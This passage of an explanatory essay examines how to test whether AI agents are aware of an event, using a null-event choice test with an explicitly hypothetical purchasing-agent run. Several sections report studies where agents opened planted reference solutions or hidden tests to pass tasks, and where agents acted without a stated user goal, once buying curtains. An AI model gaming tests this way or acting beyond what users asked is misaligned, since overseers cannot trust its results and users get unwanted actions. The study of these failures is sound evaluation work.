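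Buchanan and Foster's estimates also show how large a preference position bias can hide. For Qwen 3 14B, dividing the estimated effect of position by the estimated effect of expected return suggests that being listed first was worth about 2.2 percentage points of return. Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first option in one sample of portfolios and towards the second in another. Asking for reasoning before the answer increased the estimated bias in all four models they tested this way. A tester should therefore measure the bias on the same kind of question that the test uses.

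Averaging the choice rates over both orders removes order bias from an indifferent agent's results, but it can also hide a preference. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the first-listed option are 3 when act x comes first and 2 when act y does. The agent then chooses x 95% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, which averages to 54%. Buchanan and Foster's correction takes half the difference between the two log-odds, here 0.5, which corresponds to choosing x 62% of the time. If indifference means a rate within 5 points of 50%, the agent would count as indifferent by the simple average but not by the corrected figure.

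### Adding a small improvement

Savage's method of attaching a small bonus to one of the acts gives more direct evidence. An indifferent agent chooses whichever act carries the bonus, whereas an agent with a hidden preference may choose the act it prefers even when the bonus is on the other. GPT-4o's switches at $1,000 and $10,000 are a coarse version of this check, and offers of $2,900 and $3,100 would be more informative.

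The check also helps to distinguish indifference from incomparability, which is the inability to rank two options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts two choices about a runaway trolley. Someone deciding whether it should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to favour either, while someone deciding between their mother and a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides. A forced answer may look equally arbitrary in both cases, and the usual random utility models treat both as noise. But a small improvement would settle the first choice, while saving one more stranger would probably not settle the second.

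Schipper assumes that the agent can rank any two acts, which he calls a strong assumption. An agent that finds some acts incomparable violates it. For example, a purchasing agent may know that a supplier might share customer data but be unable to weigh privacy against price. It might show no steady preference when the tester places a stake on data sharing or on its absence, and the test would wrongly report it as unaware. If adding a $10 discount to either option also leaves its choices unchanged, the tester should not call it indifferent.

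Philosophers have used the same reasoning to argue that some values are incomparable. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in terms such as "better than". The tester doesn't need to settle that dispute, because neither incomparability nor vagueness is indifference, and neither supports a positive result. An agent can also ignore a bonus for a simpler reason, which James Griffin calls trumping: any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another (*Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An agent for which privacy trumps price would ignore every discount, but it would reveal its preference by choosing the more private supplier in both orders.

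The simplest precaution is to use prizes of the same kind, such as paying $1,000 or $1,200 for identical goods. The bonus should be worth more than the agent's position bias but less than half the stake, so that only an unaware agent tends to take the bonus in both comparisons.

This version of the test needs fewer choices because it is meant to detect a reaction rather than show that there is none. If an unaware agent takes the bonus 90% of the time, 11 choices per comparison give at least an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above one half. If it takes the bonus 68% of the time, about 45 give the same chance. But an agent that accepts any offer labelled "discount" would look unaware too, so the bonus works best alongside the equivalence test.

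### Letting the agent say "equal"

One could also give the agent more possible answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. The models could choose either value, call them equal, or say that it depends. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral, meaning "equal" or "depends".

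The rate of neutral answers varied widely between model families. When the researchers offered the same four kinds of answer in moral dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave a neutral answer nearly every time. Such large differences suggest that neutral answers partly reflect how each developer trained its models to handle sensitive questions.

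The neutral answers carried some information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values by its answers about priorities, then by its forced choices in dilemmas. When they let Llama 3.1 405B give neutral answers about priorities, and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So where the model preferred not to decide, a forced answer was mostly a poor guide to its other choices. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices remained. In simulations of human choices, Flanigan and Si similarly found that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

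The null-event test should offer "equal" and "depends" as separate answers. An unaware agent should answer "equal" when two contracts look identical to it. Answering "depends" suggests that the agent has thought of something the choice could depend on, and the tester can ask what it is. The positive control should offer the same answers. If an agent answers "equal" or "depends" when choosing between paying $1,000 and $1,200 for the same goods, its neutral answers elsewhere are not evidence of indifference.

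### A complete run

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a use of the null-event test on an AI system. The following run is hypothetical, and its results are invented.

A company's AI purchasing agent orders valves. The tester wants to know whether the agent considers that a metals price index may be higher on the delivery date than on the order date. This event suits the test because neither a rise nor the lack of one is the normal course of events, so a surcharge tied to either is equally easy to overlook. In every choice, the agent picks between a plain offer at $1,000 and a second offer that differs only in its price or in one clause of an attached contract. The full stake is $200.

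Each choice takes place in a fresh session with different supplier names, quantities and valve types, and the plain offer comes first in half of the sessions. The tester sets a margin of 10 points and plans 268 choices for each stake, enough for a joint power of 80%.

| Second offer | Times the agent chose the plain offer |
|---|---|
| $1,200 for certain | 39 of 40 |
| $1,000, plus $200 if delivery is late | 32 of 40 |
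| $1,000, plus $200 if the index rises | 138 of 268 |
| $1,000, plus $200 if the index does not rise | 129 of 268 |
| $950, plus $200 if the index rises | 38 of 120 |
| $950, plus $200 if the index does not rise | 35 of 120 |
| $1,000, plus $200 if the index rises; the prompt mentions the index | 34 of 40 |
| $1,000, plus $200 if the index does not rise; the prompt mentions the index | 33 of 40 |

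The first two rows are positive controls. The agent cares about $200, and it reacts to a conditional surcharge when the condition is late delivery, which the tester already knows matters to it. The late-delivery clause is as long as the index clauses and appears in the same place in the contract, so the agent is unlikely to be skipping that part of the text.

The next two rows show the null-event test. The agent chose the plain offer 51% of the time with one stake and 48% with the other. The 90% intervals, 46% to 57% and 43% to 53%, are both inside the 40% to 60% margin. The agent had a mild bias toward the first-listed offer, choosing it 58% of the time in both comparisons, but correcting for this barely changes the results. Given the first control, an aware agent should have chosen the plain offer about 84% of the time in at least one of these rows. Even a reaction a quarter of that size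 would fall outside the margin.

Because the $50 discount is worth less than half the stake, an aware agent should have refused it more than half the time in at least one comparison. This agent took it about 70% of the time in both. The agent could compare the offers, since a small improvement was enough to change its choices.

In the last two rows, the prompt adds that the metals index may rise or fall before delivery, without indicating which is more likely. The agent now avoids both surcharges. It chooses the plain offer 85% and 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to reactions of 1.04 and 0.93 in the random utility formula. These add up to 1.97, close to the reaction of 1.96 to a certain $200. This is the expected result for an aware agent that gives a rise a probability of about 53%. Real data would rarely match this closely with only 40 choices per row.

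The best explanation of these results is that the agent understood the index clauses but did not have the index in mind until the prompt mentioned it. Other results would have been inconclusive. If the agent had ignored the late-delivery surcharge, it might ignore conditional surcharges in general, and the tester could conclude nothing about the index from the run. If it had stayed indifferent after the prompt mentioned the index, it might have been unable to work out what the clauses cost, and the tester would need to check this before calling it unaware.

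## Why might the test give the wrong verdict on a trained policy?

The purchasing agent in the invented run chose as an unaware agent should under Schipper's theory. A trained policy can produce the same figures for other reasons. It can also react to both stakes without taking the event into account. Schipper's theorem excludes these cases by assuming that every choice follows from the agent's beliefs and its utility over payoffs, but training does not guarantee this.

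By Steele and Stefánsson's standard, which asks whether the agent could take the event into account in its current decision, the test wrongly reports unawareness when:

- the agent registers the event but does not act on it,
- the agent has the event in mind but the stakes do not move it, or
- habit fixes the agent's action whatever the stakes are.

The test wrongly indicates awareness when a word or other feature of the text changes the agent's choice without playing a part in any reasoning about the event.

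### Reacting to a word

A very small policy shows how a word can produce a false report of awareness. Suppose a policy chooses between a plain offer and a second offer on the basis of two features. The first, x₁, is how much higher the second offer's listed price is, in hundreds of dollars. The second, x₂, is 1 if the second offer's contract mentions a metals index and 0 otherwise. The policy is logistic, which means that it chooses the plain offer with probability

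P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights learned in training. After each training example, gradient descent changes w₂ by

η(y − P)x₂,

where η is the learning rate and y is 1 if the plain offer was the right choice and 0 if it was not. If no contract in training mentioned a metals index, x₂ was always zero, and so was every change to w₂. The weight keeps its starting value, which is usually a random number.

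Suppose that value is 0.8 and training has brought w₁ to 1.5. When the second offer costs $200 more for certain, the policy chooses the plain offer 95% of the time, so it passes the positive control. When the prices are equal and neither contract mentions the index, it chooses the plain offer 50% of the time. A clause that adds $200 if the index rises makes x₂ equal to 1, which raises that to 69%. A clause that adds $200 if the index does not rise has the same effect. Because the policy reacts to both stakes, the test's verdict is that the policy is aware of the index and uncertain about it, although it has learned nothing about metals prices.

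Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step shrinks w₂ by 0.1%, the weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.005 after 5,000 steps. The policy then chooses the plain offer 50.1% of the time with either clause, so the verdict is unawareness. The policy can still pass the control because the training examples keep increasing w₁. The same history of contracts therefore leads to opposite verdicts with and without weight decay, a setting that has nothing to do with metals.

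A tester can detect this error by changing the surcharge in the clause. If the surcharge doubles, an aware agent reacts more strongly, but the policy with a weight of 0.8 still chooses the plain offer 69% of the time. If the clause offers a $200 discount instead, an aware agent should favour the second offer, but this policy still avoids it. If the weight had started at −0.8, the policy would have chosen the plain offer only 31% of the time, which would look like a preference for the surcharge.

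Features that do appear in training can cause similar trouble if they always appear together. Suppose every training contract mentioned either both late delivery and a surcharge or neither. The two features always have the same value, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its starting value. The policy's response to a test contract that mentions late delivery without a surcharge then depends partly on the random starting weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes the general case for linear networks. Plain gradient descent never changes the weights in directions absent from the training inputs, which form a "frozen subspace", and the starting values of those weights keep harming performance on new inputs unless something decays them.

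Language models have a close counterpart in tokens that never occur in training. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Many models use separate embeddings for reading and predicting text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that in these models, the input embedding of an unseen token shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay to it, and otherwise stays at its starting value. Such tokens can cause garbled output, which a tester might mistake for a reaction to the event.

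*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 repositories of open-weight models. Of the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables, 67 had an input embedding with a length below one millionth for at least one token that ordinary text can produce. None of the 101 models with a single shared table did, because learning to predict text keeps updating every row of that table. OLMoE-1B-7B had 251 tokens with near-zero embeddings, none of which occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data. All but one of these embeddings had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², while the embeddings of tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

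"Metals index" consists of common words, so this problem will affect few tests. It might matter if the event's name is a product code or comes from a language with little training text.

Ordinary words can also make a model more or less likely to choose an option for reasons unrelated to the event. In some of Zhang's time-travel stories, the agent needed to read one record and leave another, harmful one unread. When notes named what each record would lock, GPT-4o-mini read the needed record less often and the harmful one more often. Zhang suggests that the notes make the model more likely to read the records they describe. A tester who looked only for a change in behaviour would count this as awareness, even though the change was in the wrong direction.

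### Seeing a solution without using it

The opposite error arises when an agent has the relevant fact in its context but does not react to it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the tasks of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software bugs), the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage emails, calendars and similar things, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They recorded how often the file or help text appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then opened the file or called the command. The table gives the results for the model gpt-oss-120b with its largest reasoning budget.

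| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.54% | 0.53% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Two other models showed the same gap, and neither used the AppWorld command in more than 6.3% of runs. A more explicit file name did not increase use. On SWE-Bench, with a different agent program, gpt-oss-120b used a file called "SOLUTION" in 8.4% of runs and a file whose name was an instruction to read the solution first in 7.0%.

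Several things did affect how often agents used what they saw.

- Tools: on SWE-Bench, adding a file editor to the command line reduced use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other, although the agent completed more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing without looking around.
- Reasoning: on Terminal-Bench, use rose from 11.1% with a small reasoning budget to 37.1% with a large one. On AppWorld it stayed close to zero throughout.
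- Instructions: on Terminal-Bench, telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised use from 23.1% to 37.1%.
- Narrow fine-tuning: a model that the researchers trained on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the same model trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. The narrowly trained model nonetheless completed more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt.

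The agents might have avoided the solution because they suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw the solution. This judge found no agent that avoided the solution out of suspicion on any benchmark, though in up to 4.9% of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. The judge could assess only what the agents wrote, so it would have missed an agent that avoided the solution without saying so. However, avoidance does not easily explain why more reasoning led agents to use the solution more often. On Terminal-Bench, asking the agent to reflect when it first saw the solution file also raised use from 37.1% to 53.3%, and directly instructing it to find and run the file raised use to 95%.

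A null-event test would probably classify many of these agents as unaware of the solution, and the judge's findings suggest that some of those verdicts would be right. On Terminal-Bench, in half of the runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the file and left it alone, it never mentioned the file in its reasoning. The text was in its context, but by Steele and Stefánsson's standard the agent may well have been unaware of what the file offered. In another 44.6% of these runs, the agent mentioned the solution in its reasoning but didn't use it. A verdict of unawareness would be wrong for some of them, though a mention can be very weak evidence of awareness. In one AppWorld run, the agent included "solution" in a list of eleven apps and then went straight to the phone app.

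### Working out the answer and choosing something else

Some agents work out what they ought to do and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. In its experiment, the model Gemma 2 27B chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. A standard rule for such problems scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus if the agent has rarely tried it. The researchers measured knowing by comparing the scores in the model's reasoning with the true scores, and doing by checking whether the model then took the option with the highest score.

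*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar task with three options to test smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. A version trained to read research papers efficiently did somewhat better, at 50.3%. These are small, old models, so the figures show that a model can reason correctly and still choose the wrong option, but not how often current agents do so.

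A gap of this kind can hide awareness from the null-event test. In the invented run with the metals index, an aware agent should have chosen the plain offer about 84% of the time for at least one stake. If it acts on what it knows in only a fraction q of runs and chooses at random in the rest, its rate is 50% plus 34q percentage points, which is inside the 10-point margin when q is below about 0.29. The positive control reveals the problem only if the agent has equal trouble acting on a plain price. An agent that handles plain prices well but conditional clauses badly passes the control and still looks unaware.

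Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure an agent's beliefs, values and actions separately. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The researchers trained probes on its activations to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap, R, is the expected value of the best move under the estimated belief minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

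For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent believes it is in cell 1 and a 20% chance that it believes it is in cell 2.

| Move | Value in cell 1 | Value in cell 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Left | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

If the agent moves left, R is 4.0 − 1.4 = 2.6. An agent that knew its cell would move up in cell 1 and left in cell 2, and have an expected value of 4.6. The remaining 0.6 of the loss (4.6 − 4.0) is the value of knowing the true state, so it comes from uncertainty rather than from acting against a belief.

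Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning seemed to bring the model's moves closer to its beliefs. It did not seem to give the model a clearer picture of the grid, because the beliefs that the probes recovered became less precise. In three other cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when the researchers asked about the same position, that the way was blocked.

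The values that the researchers inferred predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new states after reasoning, and 29.2% before, with four moves to choose from, so some of the measured gap may come from errors in those values. The three collisions avoid this problem because walking into a wall makes no sense under any plausible values, but three cases are too few to show how common the failure is. The model also answered the questions separately from its decision, so it may not have considered the wall when it moved.

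### Noticing the stakes and holding back

An agent might not respond to stakes because it does not want the prize, as when models did not write better essays for outcomes they preferred, or because the prize is too small. The positive control detects both problems if it uses the same prize in the same setting, but it may miss an agent that wants the prize and declines it on principle.

Newer models provide some evidence of such restraint. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted reference solutions and hidden tests in 89 command-line tasks. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With no added instruction, the agents opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are not directly comparable with those of gpt-oss-120b, because opening the tests also counted, and the researchers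 did not record how often agents saw the files and left them alone.

A general request to avoid unintended ways of solving the task reduced the rate by roughly half in four of the five models. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 30.7% to 17.4%. In the fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. The request did not say where the files were or what they contained, so the drop suggests that some agents recognised a shortcut and declined it. In a null-event test, an agent like this may ignore both stakes even though it understands them. A purchasing agent told not to speculate on metals prices might disregard any clause about the index while still avoiding a plain surcharge. It would pass the control, and the test would wrongly classify it as unaware.

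### Acting from habit

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* how strongly a familiar sequence of steps can determine an agent's next action. They took 400 moments from the middle of household tasks, simple science experiments and online shopping trips, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available moves, and the prompt gave it the option of asking the user a question. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless took an action in 81.3% of responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in the science experiments and 94.6% in the shopping trips.

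The agents were more likely to act when the situation suggested a next step. For example, when an agent has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe, whether or not the user wants the phone there. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

Acting without a task is not always a mistake, since some actions only gather information or would suit many goals. But agents also took actions that depended on the missing task, often after noticing that it was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shopping trips and acknowledged in 920 of them that it did not know what the user wanted. The language model that classified the responses judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the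 prompt did not state the user's goal, but it inferred that it must have had a reason for selecting grey curtains earlier and bought them.

Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the habit. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on records of successful tasks and found that the models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current situation as training went on. Attention alone is weak evidence, because later words can carry the same information, so the researchers also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated that action more often as training continued. Training a model to restate the task before acting did not solve the problem. One such model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

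For a purchasing agent that has already selected a product, size and quantity, the obvious next step is likewise to place the order. A surcharge clause that appears at this point may not change what the agent does. If the positive control appears at the same step, the agent will ignore that too, and the tester will know that the test is inconclusive. The test gives the wrong verdict if the tester runs the control earlier, while the agent is still comparing offers, or if a higher listed price interrupts the routine but a clause does not.

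### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when the tester changes something else. This table lists those predictions, not measured results. "Naming the event" means mentioning it in the prompt without saying how likely it is.

| Explanation | Positive control | Naming the event | Raising the stakes | Inspecting internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
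| The agent is aware of the event and acts on it | Reacts | Little change | Reacts more strongly | Event present and connected to the payoffs |
| The agent is unaware of the event | Reacts | Begins to react to the stakes | Still no reaction | Little trace of the event until the prompt names it |
| It registers the event but does not act on it | Reacts, if the control is easier to act on | Little change, or a reaction if the reminder is beside the options | Perhaps a weak reaction | Event present |
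| The prizes do not move it | No reaction | No change | Reacts only if the stakes were too small | Event may be present |
| It holds back on principle | Reacts, if the principle does not cover the control | No change | No change | Event present, perhaps with the reason for ignoring it |
| Habit fixes its action | No reaction at the same step of the task | No change | Little or no change | Event may be present or absent |
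| It reacts to a word | Reacts | Reacts even if no payoff depends on the event | Same reaction as before | Word present, with no connection to the payoffs |

Naming the event is the easiest of these checks, but it doesn't clearly separate an agent that never thought of the event from one that failed to apply what it knew. The reminders in Zhang's experiments could have helped with either failure. In the replies that Zhang read, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly described the harmful record as a useful source of information, as if they had not thought of the consequence. Some replies, like the one about the calligraphy scrolls, stated the consequence correctly. If a reminder makes the agent react, the tester can rule out indifference to the prizes, and probably habit, but may need to read the agent's reasoning to narrow the explanation.

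Raising the stakes mainly helps show when a prize was too small or the agent was reacting to a word. But a very large surcharge may draw attention to the clause that states it, so a reaction that appears only at $20,000 could mean the agent has just become aware of the event.

Inspecting representations can be less direct than it seems, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well from a set of activations how decided the model was about its next move. But when they pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a push in a random direction. Adding a sentence to the written reasoning in favour of the runner-up worked far better. It changed the model's choice every time when the model gave its favoured move a probability below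 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was above 95%.

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the agent is unaware. In the same grid world, probes recovered the agent's position less accurately after it had reasoned, even though its moves had become more consistent with its estimated beliefs. So a tester should not overrule a clear behavioural result because of a probe alone. Probes are more useful when behaviour leaves two explanations open, such as unawareness and deliberate restraint, and when the tester can confirm the result by changing the text.

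### Whether the distinction matters for behaviour

Savage dismissed states of mind that show up only under interrogation, and an evaluator who cares only about behaviour might likewise ask why the explanation for an agent's choices matters. If a purchasing agent keeps signing contracts that cost the company $200 whenever an index rises, the company loses the same amount whether the agent never thought of the index or thought of it and did nothing. The evaluator needs only the choice rates to predict what the agent will do with the same contracts in the same setting.

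The explanation matters when the evaluator wants to change the behaviour or predict it in a new setting. A reminder should help an agent that is unaware, but probably not one that acts from habit or does not care about the money. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected discoveries, and none worked. Liu, Lin and colleagues had more success against habit with a training method that penalises a model if its predicted response becomes less sensitive to a change of task. Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

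A false report of awareness could do more harm, because it gives the evaluator no reason to look further. The logistic policy avoids contracts that contain the words "metals index", so it seems to manage the risk. If a supplier writes "the published price of copper" instead, the policy no longer reacts and accepts the surcharge half the time. The evaluator could have discovered this by rewording the clause and by turning the surcharge into a discount, without any theory of what the policy is aware of.

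An evaluator interested only in behaviour can ignore the difference between two explanations if they predict the same choices under every wording, stake, reminder and setting that the agent will meet. But an agent that signs costly contracts because it is unaware of the index will, in some of those circumstances, choose differently from one that signs them out of habit. If the agent is unaware of the index, the company could add a sentence about it to the prompt. If the agent signs out of habit, the company might have to redesign the ordering process so that the agent compares the contracts before it opens the order form.
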